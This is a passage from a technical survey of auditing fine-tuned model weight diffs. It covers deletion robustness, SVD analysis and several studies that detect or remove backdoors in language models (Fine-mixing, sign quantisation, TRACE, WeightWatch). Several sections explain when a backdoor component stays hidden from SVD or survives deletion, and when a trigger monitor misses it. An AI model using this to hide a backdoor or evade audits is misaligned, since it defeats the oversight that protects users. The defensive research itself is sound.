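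Experiments that distort diffs in other ways also suggest that the sums matter more than the individual entries. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) raised the size of every entry in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's diff to the power 0.5 or 1.5, kept the signs, and rescaled the result to the original average size. The GSM8K score fell from 75.5 to 74.7 with the power 0.5 and to 75.4 with 1.5. They also shuffled the sizes among positions, but not the signs. Even a complete shuffle hardly affected scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, though GSM8K scores fell gradually as the shuffled share rose. Changing the average size clearly harmed performance.

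Tang and colleagues could even reverse many of the signs. They flipped a random share of the entries and enlarged the others to keep the expected output the same. If half the entries flip, the other half must triple, because 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The variance formula helps explain why this works. Multipliers of 3 and −1 have a variance of 4, the same as drop-and-rescale at a keep rate of 0.2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept a reasonable GSM8K score with up to 60% of the signs flipped, which adds as much noise as a keep rate of about 0.14.

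An auditor therefore can't assume that the sign or size of any one entry is informative. However, these tests used benchmark scores, so they cover only what the benchmarks measure.

### Shiromani's law for a whole model

Averaging within one layer doesn't determine what happens to the final output, because a model has many layers and some outputs affect its replies more than others. Shiromani extended the argument to next-token probabilities. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged models is approximately

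KL ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries F_ii measure how strongly each weight affects the probabilities alone. The off-diagonal entries measure whether changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other.

This formula lets us compare diffs of different sizes. Leverage is the KL divergence a diff produces, divided by the KL divergence that random weight changes of the same total size produce from the same checkpoint. A leverage of 1 means the diff moves the outputs no more than random changes would. In the released 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Shiromani measured, leverage was about 5 for SFT stages, 388 to 1,508 for RLVR and 378 to 22,570 for DPO. It was near 1 for long stretches of pretraining.

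A second comparison isolates the agreement between entries. It keeps the size and position of every entry in the diff but gives each one a random sign. With random signs, reinforcement and cancellation average out, and only the diagonal part Σ F_ii Δ_i² remains. The ratio of the real diff to its sign-flipped versions is

ρ_sign = (Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j) / (Σ_i F_ii Δ_i²)

For a single output on a single prompt, F_ij is proportional to x_i x_j, and ρ_sign is exactly the N of the previous calculation. (Tang's sign flips are much milder than this comparison, because they enlarge the unflipped entries to preserve the average.)

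The law follows in two steps. Deletion adds an error to each entry with mean zero and variance ((1−p)/p) Δ_i². Because these errors are independent, only the diagonal of F matters on average, and the expected KL divergence from the intact tuned model is ½ · ((1−p)/p) · Σ F_ii Δ_i². Dividing by the KL divergence that fine-tuning itself produced gives

relative damage ≈ (1−p) / (p · ρ_sign)

Shiromani's deletion measurements on six published diffs test the law. The models have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and ρ_sign ranges from 0.6 to 1,012. The table compares predicted and measured damage for two of the diffs.

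| Diff | ρ_sign | Keep rate | Predicted damage | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, RLVR stage | 474 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Same | 474 | 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Same | 474 | 0.01 | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.4 | 0.5 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Same | 18.4 | 0.1 | 49% | 53% |

Across all six diffs, the measured damage stayed within a factor of 2.1 of the prediction wherever the prediction was below about 50%.

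Some of the misses have an identifiable cause. Damage to OLMo-2-1B's DPO diff was 1.75 times the prediction at every keep rate. The law takes F from the starting checkpoint, but the damage depends on F at the tuned model, where random weight changes had 1.68 times as much effect. The miss was larger for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose diff has 12% of the norm of the weights. Its damage was already 2.1 times the prediction at a keep rate of 0.5.

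The law assumes small changes, so it breaks down once the predicted damage passes about 100%. Deletion has already failed by that point anyway. Diffs with ρ_sign of about 6 or less, which is typical of SFT, reach it by the time the keep rate falls to 0.1.

#### What the law implies for different kinds of training

Solving the formula for p gives the keep rate needed to hold the damage to a chosen level ε:

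p ≈ 1 / (1 + ε · ρ_sign)

To limit damage to 5%, an auditor could keep 4% of OLMo-2-1B's RLVR diff but would need 52% of the Qwen diff. The two SFT stages of Olmo-3-7B have ρ_sign of 3.0 and 3.5, so an auditor would need about 85% of each diff. Keeping a random half should cause around 30% damage, and perhaps more, since these stages moved the weights further than the R1 distillation did. Shiromani did not run the deletion test on either stage.

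The claim that a random half is enough is therefore much safer for RL and DPO than for heavy SFT, at least when the measure is KL divergence.

Redundancy also seems to decline as training moves the weights further. In one SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage fell from 267 to 35 while the diff grew about fivefold. Leverage declined in all the standard SFT and DPO runs in Shiromani's main comparison, but stayed between about 200 and 320 in short RL runs on mathematics. These figures are for overall leverage, but in the released post-training diffs ρ_sign was usually within a factor of two of it. A backdoor that a developer adds with a brief, light update may therefore be more redundant than one learned during a long SFT stage.

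Deleting the small entries first also uses up redundancy. The Tülu-3 DPO diff has 76% zeros as stored and a ρ_sign of 9,844. When Shiromani set more of its small entries to zero, ρ_sign fell to 3,368 at 92% zeros and 1,113 at 96%. Overall leverage hardly changed at 92%, which means the surviving entries still moved the outputs strongly for their size. But there were fewer entries to average over, so a further random deletion would do more damage.

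### Many entries, one direction

A diff can be spread evenly over its entries and still act in a single direction, so redundancy among entries doesn't rule out a concentrated structure for an auditor to find. The calculations below show this for an idealized matrix. They are not a published finding.

Take an n × n diff of rank 1,

ΔW = σ · u · vᵀ

where v is the only input direction it responds to, u is the only output direction it affects, and σ is its strength. Suppose every entry of u and v is ±1/√n. Then every entry of ΔW is ±σ/n, and no entry stands out.

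If we keep a random half of the entries and double them, each entry becomes 0 or ±2σ/n, so the error in each entry is σ/n in size, with a random sign. The error is then as large as the diff in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), since both have norm σ.

The two matrices have very different shapes, though. All of the diff's strength is in one direction, while the error is random and spreads over all n. The largest singular value of a random n × n matrix with independent entries of size s is about 2s√n, which here gives

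2 · (σ/n) · √n = 2σ/√n

For n = 4,096, the largest singular value of the noise is 3% of σ, so the SVD of the random half would return u and v almost unchanged as its strongest directions. The noise value would be about 9% of σ at a keep rate of 0.1 and about 31% at 0.01.

The sum of squared singular values doubles, from σ² to 2σ², so the stable rank rises from 1 to about 2. The ordinary rank rises from 1 to nearly 4,096. These increases in the summary statistics don't mean that the model has learned anything more complicated.

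#### A weak component in a larger diff

A backdoor is more likely to be a small part of a diff that mostly does something else. Suppose the whole diff has Frobenius norm F, with all entries of size F/n, and contains a weak rank-1 component of strength τ. This component has input direction b and output direction a, and the entries within each direction are equal in size.

As before, keeping a random half adds a random error of size F/n to every entry. When the input points along b, the component contributes τ in the output direction a. The errors contribute a weighted sum of n² random numbers in that direction, which is typically only F/n in size. So the component can still act reliably along a if τ is well above F/n.

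Finding it by SVD is much harder, because the auditor doesn't know a or b and has to search all directions. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the threshold for this kind of noise is F/√n. If the component is weaker than that, the leading singular vectors of the noisy matrix carry essentially no information about it. Even at twice the threshold, the recovered direction has a squared cosine similarity of only about 0.75 with the true one.

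| Quantity | Formula | Share of F at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error along the component's own directions | F/n | 0.024% |
| Weakest component that SVD of the half can detect | F/√n | 1.6% |
| Largest singular value of the error | 2F/√n | 3.1% |

If a component has 0.5% of the diff's norm, deletion would change its effect along a by about 5%. The behaviour might well survive, but the SVD of the random half would not reveal the component. An auditor who has the complete diff should decompose that instead, since deletion only adds noise. Even in the complete diff, the rest of the update can hide a weak component.

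The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The matrix is square, and the entries of the diff are equal in size.
- Deletions are independent of one another.
- The rest of the diff has little effect along a and b.
- Later layers respond to the output along a and largely ignore the noise in other directions.

The last of these is the most doubtful. On an input along b, the total noise in the output has length about F/√n, three times the effect of the 0.5% component. The noise is spread over 4,096 output directions, but a later layer sensitive to some of them could still behave differently.

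### Rarely triggered behaviour

Both N and ρ_sign depend on the prompts. Shiromani found that leverage varied greatly with the kind of text. For OLMo-2-1B's RLVR diff, it was 1,354 on plain mathematical problems and 77 on Wikipedia articles. Even within the main test collection, 1% of token positions accounted for 11% to 44% of the measured effect of the released diffs.

A rarely triggered backdoor could therefore be much more fragile than the average damage suggests. Suppose that on ordinary prompts all 4,096 terms of one output have size c and the same sign, so deleting half causes a 1.6% error, which is all a benchmark would measure. Suppose also that on prompts with the trigger, the signs of those terms are random and a backdoor adds c/50 to each term. The backdoor then contributes about 82c, while the error from deleting half of the whole diff is still 64c, or 78% of the backdoor's contribution.

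The backdoor could also survive easily. If it is spread over 4,096 outputs and a later layer adds them up in the right proportions, the error falls by another factor of 64, to about 1.2%. Training on triggered examples should produce agreement between terms on those examples, just as it does for any other task. We can't tell from theory alone whether a backdoor survives, and the experiments so far have tested related operations rather than drop-and-rescale itself.

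#### Resetting a random share of the weights

The closest test is in *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to remove backdoors from BERT models. It kept a random share of the backdoored weights, reset the others to their pretrained values, and then briefly retrained the mixed model on clean examples. Resetting those weights is the same as randomly deleting entries from the diff without rescaling the rest.

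On film reviews with a trigger word, keeping about 30% of the weights suppressed the backdoor even without retraining, but it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The backdoor may have failed because the update, which was not rescaled, was down to about 30% of its average strength.

With retraining, the method suppressed the backdoor when Zhang and colleagues kept between 5% and 30% of the weights. The 30% limit suggests that this backdoor would have survived in a random half of the weights, even at half its average strength. When they kept the weights that had changed most, the upper limit was 5%, so a small set of the largest changes was enough to preserve the backdoor. In a harder case, with a trigger sentence and a question-answering dataset, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time at every share of the weights they tried keeping.

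Retraining on 64 clean examples without resetting any weights left the attack on film reviews with a 100% success rate. When the random reset was added and suspicious word embeddings were also restored, the average success rate over seven attacks fell to 17%, while accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 89.5%. Resetting some weights and retraining on clean data can thus remove a backdoor and keep the model's ordinary skill. An auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would not notice that the backdoor was gone.

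#### Keeping only the signs

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, tested a different kind of damage on larger models. They replaced every entry of the diff with its sign times a shared multiplier, which keeps all the entries but removes all information about their relative sizes. They adjusted the multiplier to keep the model's outputs close to the original on a calibration dataset.

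Full fine-tuning on 200 examples, half of them with a trigger, instilled two backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, and the other made it open its reply with a fixed sentence about a watermark. The table gives each backdoor's success rate with the trigger present, before and after compression, for the longest training runs.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
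| Llama-2-7B | 47% → 0% | 95% → 9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65% → 1% | 62% → 13% |
| Qwen2-7B | 76% → 16% | 32% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% → 64% | 83% → 34% |

Compressing the entire model instead, with two standard methods, left the backdoors almost untouched. The loss therefore came from distorting the diff.

However, several of these behaviours were also common without the trigger. Qwen2-7B complied with harmful requests more often without the trigger (84%) than with it, and Llama-2-7B produced the fixed sentence on 54% of ordinary prompts. The clearest backdoor was in Llama-2-13B, which complied with harmful requests 65% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it. Compression reduced the triggered rate to 1%.

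Liu and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary performance as bearable, usually under 10%. But they measure that percentage against the tuned model's total score, much of which the model could achieve before tuning. On a trivia test, the original Llama-2-13B scored 54.3% and the backdoored version scored 68.3%. Compression reduced the backdoored model's score to 59.4%, removing nearly two thirds of the improvement. The backdoor was still more fragile than the trivia gain.

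Other work suggests the opposite. Shiromani cites a 2026 study of sparse edits to model behaviour in which keeping only the signs of the edits preserved the effect and randomizing the signs removed it. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack on people who merge several models into one, and reports that sparsifying a backdoor's diff made the attack more successful after merging.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a model organism with a known trigger, keeping a random half of the entries in its diff, doubling them, and measuring the triggered behaviour alongside the ordinary benchmarks. They should repeat the test with many random draws. Shiromani's damage figures differed by at most 21% between two draws, but a backdoor that depends on a few large entries could survive one draw and disappear in the next.

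## Whether a behaviour can be traced to particular weights

Redundancy is the biggest problem for an audit that tries to find which weights produce a behaviour. An auditor might want to know this in order to remove the behaviour or recognize it in another model. In a necessity test, the auditor restores the suspected weights to their base values and leaves the rest of the diff in place. If the behaviour disappears, those changes were necessary for it. In a sufficiency test, the auditor keeps only the suspected changes and restores everything else. If the behaviour remains, those changes are enough to produce it, at least when combined with the base model's other weights.

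The two tests can give different results when the weight difference is redundant. Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever an internal score exceeds 1, and fine-tuning made two separate changes, A and B, that each add 1.5 to the score.

| Changes in place | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Present |
| B only (necessity test of A, sufficiency test of B) | 1.5 | Present |
| A only (necessity test of B, sufficiency test of A) | 1.5 | Present |
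| Neither | 0 | Absent |

The necessity tests suggest that neither change matters, while the sufficiency tests suggest that each can produce the whole behaviour on its own. Both results are correct because A and B are two copies of the same thing, so the auditor has to remove both to end the behaviour. If the threshold were 2, removing either change would end the behaviour, and neither would be enough alone to produce it.

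If a random half of the diff would pass a sufficiency test, a pass by the suspected weights is weak evidence that the behaviour is located in them. The auditor therefore needs to compare the suspected weights with random sets of the same size.

### Removing and keeping updates in CLIP

Liao and colleagues ran both tests, with random controls, on their fine-tuned CLIP models. Each block of these models has an attention layer, which moves information between parts of an image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each part separately. Within attention, the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output (VO) matrices determine what the layer passes on. The researchers tested the VO changes and the MLP changes separately. They measured necessity as the accuracy lost when they restored a group of weights, and sufficiency as

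recovery = (accuracy with only this group's changes − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

The table gives their results. The last column is the share of the base model's errors that both partial models corrected, one with only the VO changes and the other with only the MLP changes.

| Setting | Accuracy, base → tuned | Points lost without VO changes | Recovery, VO only | Points lost without MLP changes | Recovery, MLP only | Errors both corrected |
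|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% | 79% |
| Flowers, larger model | 78.7% → 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% | 52% |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% | 81% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% | 25% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% | 40% |

The chart results come close to the two-copy example. Undoing the VO changes did not lower accuracy, yet the VO changes alone raised it from 13.6% to 82.2%. Liao and colleagues had expected the VO changes alone to recover at most 25% of the gain, but these changes recovered more than that in all five settings. The two groups were less interchangeable on the aircraft photographs, where removing either one clearly lowered accuracy and neither alone came close to recovering the full gain. The MLP changes recovered more than the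 VO changes in every setting, but the MLP also has four times as many weights as the VO matrices.

The overlap in corrected errors is weaker evidence of duplication than it looks, because two accurate models will correct many of the same errors by chance. The observed overlap exceeded chance by only 1.8 percentage points on the charts and 11.4 points on the aircraft, and some of that excess may come from images that are easy for any model. The two groups of changes can produce the same answers but may compute them differently.

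Some of the damage also did not show up in accuracy. On the charts, restoring the VO weights left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average margin (the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes) from 7.6 to 6.1. The margin fell in all five settings. Similarly, removing A in the two-copy example halves the score without visibly changing behaviour.

The random controls show that location still matters to some extent. In every setting, the VO changes recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of the ten random sets with the same number of weights, and they beat the random average by about 0.19 to 0.29 of the full improvement. On the aircraft, accuracy was 49.3% with the VO changes and at most 40.4% with the random sets. The sets were not matched for the total size of the changes, so larger VO changes may explain part of the lead.

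A further experiment suggests that one group of weight changes can compensate for damage to another. Removing 56 directions in the VO changes that matched the task's vocabulary lowered the fully tuned chart model's accuracy by 2.9 points. A similar removal from the model with only the VO changes eliminated about 37% of the accuracy gain, presumably because that model had no MLP changes to compensate.

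Liao and colleagues warn that ablation, which means removing part of a model and measuring what it loses, can mislead auditors. A capability can persist after an auditor removes the updates that seemed to support it, and a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that those updates contributed nothing. The researchers recommend testing the edited model's behaviour directly, using continuous scores as well as accuracy, and adding sufficiency tests where appropriate. An auditor who deletes the weights suspected of causing a backdoor would therefore need to run the edited model on prompts containing the trigger to check whether the deletion worked.

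All five settings use image classifiers trained with the same recipe, so the exact percentages may not hold for language models. But the logical problem applies to any model with redundant updates.

### The smallest update that keeps a behaviour

David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, asked how much of an update a behaviour needs, without first guessing where it is. They trained LoRA adapters on language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, compressed each finished adapter to several sizes, and loaded each compressed version back into the base model. Their compression rounds every value to a few bits. Below one bit per value, it also drops some of the adapter's rank-1 pieces. They then measured

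retained gain = (base loss − loss after compression) / (base loss − loss with the full adapter)

on examples held out from training. The behavioural rate is the smallest file, in bits per value of the original adapter, that retains at least 90% of the gain.

The rate depends on the base model as well as the training data. Keeping 90% of what the model learned from a mathematics dataset took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a closely related model. The measured rate also depends on the compression method, so it is only an upper limit on the bits required to preserve the behaviour.

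Similarity in weights was a poor guide to similarity in behaviour. On Mistral-7B, at about one bit per value, David and colleagues compared uniform rounding with a method designed to minimize the numerical error in the adapter's weights. The error-minimizing method had a slightly lower relative error (0.54 against 0.56), but it retained 3% of the gain on GSM8K, while uniform rounding retained 86%. The error-minimizing method saved space by removing whole rows of the adapter that contributed little to the numerical error but mattered to the behaviour.

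The size of the changes was also a poor guide to which layers mattered. The updates were about equally large at every depth, but reducing precision in the last third of the layers did the most damage. A list of the weights that changed most is therefore weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. The largest changes may be enough to produce the behaviour, as they were for one of the BERT backdoors in *Fine-mixing*, but smaller changes elsewhere may also be enough.

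#### Useful and harmful effects in one update

David and colleagues also trained adapters on corrupted data. They paired each mathematics question with the worked reasoning for a different question but kept the correct final answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this training reduced GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter to about half a bit per value raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than the original model's.

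To find out why, they split the corrupted updates into 16 singular directions, ordered by strength, and tested every consecutive run of them. The strongest directions caused most of the harm, a middle group helped, and the weakest had little effect. Useful and harmful effects of the same training can therefore be in different directions, so an auditor might be able to remove the harmful effects and keep the useful ones.

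But the harm also depended on strength. With only the strongest direction in place, accuracy was 39.6% at 16-bit precision and 81.4% after rounding to one bit. Rounding shrinks the update, and scaling down the 16-bit update closed most of that gap. So a direction can be damaging at full strength but harmless or even useful when weaker. Calling it "the harmful component" would be misleading without specifying its strength.

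An auditor who evaluated a compressed copy of this adapter would have found a model better than the base, while the uncompressed version failed more than three quarters of the questions. An audit therefore has to test the weights that the developer will deploy. It is not yet known whether accidental errors in training data separate in the same way as this deliberate corruption.

### Whether different runs leave the same mark

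An auditor probably can't learn which weights changed for a behaviour in one model and check only those weights in every later model. That would work only if training the behaviour always changed the same weights, which is doubtful given the experiments in which training a random 1% of the weights was enough. Other work shows that even less similar changes can improve the same task.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, did not train the weights at all. They added random Gaussian noise to every weight of a pretrained model and tested the result, repeating this up to thousands of times per model. For a required improvement m, they define the density of solutions as

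δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

where θ is the pretrained weights and ε is the noise. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this probability rose with model size. The helpful perturbations also tended to be specialists that improved some tasks and harmed others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They scored up to 5,000 random perturbations on a small set of problems, kept the best 50, and chose each answer by a vote among those 50 models. The method mostly matched or beat standard post-training with the same amount of training computation. Two random perturbations of a 3-billion-parameter model have a cosine similarity of around 0.00002, so two nearly orthogonal diffs can improve performance on the same task.

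This result is limited evidence about hidden behaviours. The best single perturbation did much worse than the 50 together. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 19.0 points from putting answers it already had into the required format and 12.3 from correctly answering questions it had previously got wrong. Random noise apparently brings out abilities that the pretrained model nearly has. Sycophancy might be one of these, since most chat models have some tendency towards it, but a response to one particular access code almost certainly is not.

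Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, produced another unusual kind of diff. Their deletion tuning sets some of the base model's own weights, not entries of a diff, to zero and leaves all the others exactly as they were. It works on the gate projection, one of the matrices in each MLP. Every weight W in that matrix gets an adjustable number G, and during training the model uses

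W · σ(αG)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only G. As α increases, the multiplier moves closer to either 0 or 1, and at the end every weight with a negative G becomes zero.

Zeroing less than 0.05% of Llama-3-8B's weights, chosen through reinforcement learning on GSM8K, raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The method also matched full fine-tuning on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model but fell short on small models, reaching 54.4% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama where full fine-tuning reached 60.5%. The choice of weights was essential, since zeroing weights according to a standard pruning score, without any training, never raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points.

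Every nonzero entry in a deletion-tuning diff is the base weight with its sign reversed, so a list of changed weights would look nothing like the list from full tuning. The two models reach the same accuracy but give quite different probabilities to the next token. On GSM8K prompts, the KL divergence from the base model reached 1.5 for the fully tuned Llama-3-8B and stayed at or below 0.05 for the deletion-tuned one. This is good evidence that a skill can come from very different weight changes, but weaker evidence that a whole pattern of behaviour can.

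Lu and colleagues suggest that comparing which weights are deleted for different tasks could help locate what post-training changes. They have not tested this, and an auditor would first need to know whether the same weights are deleted in repeated runs on the same task.

### A common trace of harmful training

Different runs can share a pattern across many weights even when no particular weight is reliable. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, found such a pattern for training that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, compares an unknown diff with diffs from known training:

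1. Starting from the same base model, train several reference models to comply with harmful requests, several to refuse them, and several on harmless tasks such as mathematics and code.
2. Average the diffs within each group. Then average the refusal and harmless results to get a single non-harmful reference.
3. Find the non-negative amounts of the harmful reference (γ_C) and the non-harmful reference (γ_N) that together best approximate the unknown diff.
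4. Calculate the score γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the best fit uses 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the non-harmful one, the score is 0.25. The auditor never has to run the unknown model or see its training data. By default, the calculation uses only the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 test models from four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the share of harmful examples in the data from 0% to 100%. Within each base model, ranking the test models by score nearly matched ranking them by their share of harmful data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. This could have reflected mere exposure to harmful prompts, so they also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, teaching one to comply and the other to refuse. A randomly chosen compliant model scored higher than a randomly chosen refusing one 98.8% of the time.

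Detection was weaker when harmful examples were rare. The corresponding figure for telling harmful from purely harmless training, where chance is 50%, was 99.5% when 5% of the examples were harmful and 72% when 1% were.

#### Transfer between LoRA and full fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for a common trace is that references made with one training method worked on models trained with the other. LoRA references ordered fully tuned models with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991, and full-tuning references ordered LoRA models with correlations of 0.936 to 0.991.

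Yet in three of the four base models, the direction separating harmful from non-harmful training was almost unrelated between the two methods, with cosine similarities of 0.003 to 0.006. In the fourth, OLMo, the similarity was 0.951. One possible explanation is that a tiny overlap is enough when it is consistent. The query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have about 670 million entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00004, roughly 150 times smaller than 0.006. An auditor comparing individual weights would probably miss this overlap, but could detect it by summing over all of them.

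Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when the references account for almost none of the unknown diff. An auditor should therefore check how well the fitted combination matches the diff before relying on the score.

#### What TRACE needs in advance

The auditor needs the correct base model, examples of the suspected kind of training, and enough computing power to train the references. Four to eight models per group gave nearly the same results as the full set of 16, so the minimum is roughly 12 to 24 short training runs for each base model.

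The more serious requirement is knowing what to look for. Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on models with a backdoor that made them give toxic replies whenever the prompt contained "SolidGoldMagikarp". With the original references, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one only 23% of the time, well below chance. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised this to 72% on average, ranging from 56% for OLMo to 99% for Qwen. With eight such references, it was about 35%. These references contained the same backdoor as the test models, an advantage an auditor facing an unknown trigger would not have.

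The score is also better evidence of the kind of training than of how the model behaves. Its correlation with the success of attacks designed to elicit harmful replies was 0.72 to 0.93, but fell to between −0.18 and 0.52 after Bao and colleagues accounted for the type and length of training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, mostly on sets of 100 examples, although the ordering also held in a test with 10,000 mixed examples on two of the base models.

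#### Using part of a diff

The trace is spread across the model, so an auditor can find it without the whole diff. An evenly spaced quarter of the layers still gave rank correlations of 0.968 to 0.987. A quarter from the middle of the model gave slightly higher correlations, of 0.983 to 0.990, and was consistently better than a quarter from the early layers. An auditor who can get only some of a tuned model's layers could therefore check for a suspected kind of training, as long as the full base model is available for training the references.

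## Reading the strongest directions of the weight diff

Unlike TRACE, singular value decomposition (SVD) requires no examples of the suspected training. An auditor can begin with the strongest rank-1 pieces of any weight diff and see what they do. For one matrix,

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

where σ_i is the strength of piece i, v_i is its input direction and u_i is its output direction, both of length 1. Given an activation *a*, the diff adds

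ΔW·a = Σ σ_i (v_i·a) u_i

to the layer's output. Each piece measures how far the activation points along v_i, multiplies that by σ_i and adds the corresponding amount of u_i.

Starting with the strongest pieces makes sense only if they tend to be the ones that matter for behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give one reason to expect this. Suppose every training step presents a matrix with the same input v. The gradient at step t is then some column vector g_t times vᵀ, and with learning rate η the changes from T steps add up to

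ΔW = −η (g_1 + … + g_T) vᵀ

If a weight matrix receives the same input activations throughout fine-tuning, the sum of its gradients has rank 1 whatever the loss function. A backdoor's trigger may come close to this case, since it probably produces similar activations in every training example that contains it. Varied text adds components with many different input directions, each likely to be weaker than the trigger's.

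### Detecting a trigger in use

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a tuned model while people use it:

1. In each layer, compute the diffs of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, which are the attention output matrix and the down-projection of the MLP.
2. Decompose each diff and keep the output directions of its 20 strongest pieces, which gives 40 directions per layer.
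3. Run the tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. For each new conversation, raise a flag if any similarity falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range. Then widen the range to include the new value.

If a trigger pushes activations unusually far along one of these directions, the monitor flags its first use. It may miss the second, because the first use has widened the range. It may also miss the first use if the trigger already appeared in the ordinary conversations from step 3.

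Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, so for the 32-layer Llama 2 7B the monitor tracks 1,160 directions. With so many directions, ordinary conversations will sometimes set a new record by chance. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary conversations and then processes another from the same source. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one has a 1/n chance of setting a record high and the same chance of setting a record low. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n.

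After 45,000 conversations, roughly the number in the backdoor experiments, this bound is 5.2%. Keeping separate ranges for user and assistant tokens doubles it to about 10%. The average false-positive rates in the experiments were much lower, at 0.2% to 0.7%, perhaps because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once. The bound assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones, so a change in what users ask about could cause many more false alarms.

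#### Results on backdoors

The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Some were trained with LoRA and others with full fine-tuning. Five came from a competition in which the organisers poisoned the data for RLHF, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged.

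| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% |
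| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Poisoned PPO | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The weakest result was for a LoRA model with the trigger words "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the monitor had already processed many ordinary conversations containing "2024" or "OpenAI". When they trained a similar model with three rare trigger words, detection rose to 53% before the reply, but only to 70% by the end of it. The common words therefore seem to explain only part of the weak result.

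The full fine-tuning results also depended on the training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, poor training data made the models incoherent, and the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of completions for the three kinds of trigger. After the researchers generated better data and retrained the models, the rates rose to those in the table. Another developer's backdoor might be harder to detect.

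A flag also doesn't prove that the model will misbehave. The fully tuned models learned their backdoors at around training step 250, but the monitor already flagged every use of the single-word triggers at step 100. Training had apparently changed how the model processed those words before the harmful behaviour became reliable.

The PPO results are more convincing because each diff is between the pretrained Llama 2 and the finished model, so the backdoor had to stand out from ordinary safety training in the same diff. In one of the five models, a single direction from layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who examined only the top few would have missed it.

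A simpler monitor, which flagged prompts when the two models' activations were unusually far apart, caught between 12% and 97% of the triggers at a false-positive rate of 2%. Safety training also changes the activations on ordinary harmful requests. Looking at directions separately can distinguish this change from the backdoor's, but measuring only its size cannot.

Subtracting the base model also improved detection. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the tuned weights instead of the difference, they still detected every trigger in two of the PPO models. In the other three, they detected only 7%, 43% and 45% of triggers, even with a false-positive rate of about 10%.

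#### Unlearned topics and removing a direction

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published models trained this way, treating questions about the forgotten material as the unusual inputs. The monitor flagged 91% of completions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for Circuit Breaker, a model trained to break down when it starts producing harmful content. It flagged only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

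These models also allowed a test of whether the directions affect behaviour or merely accompany it. When the monitor flags direction u, the researchers can remove that direction from the activation:

a_new = a − (a·u) u

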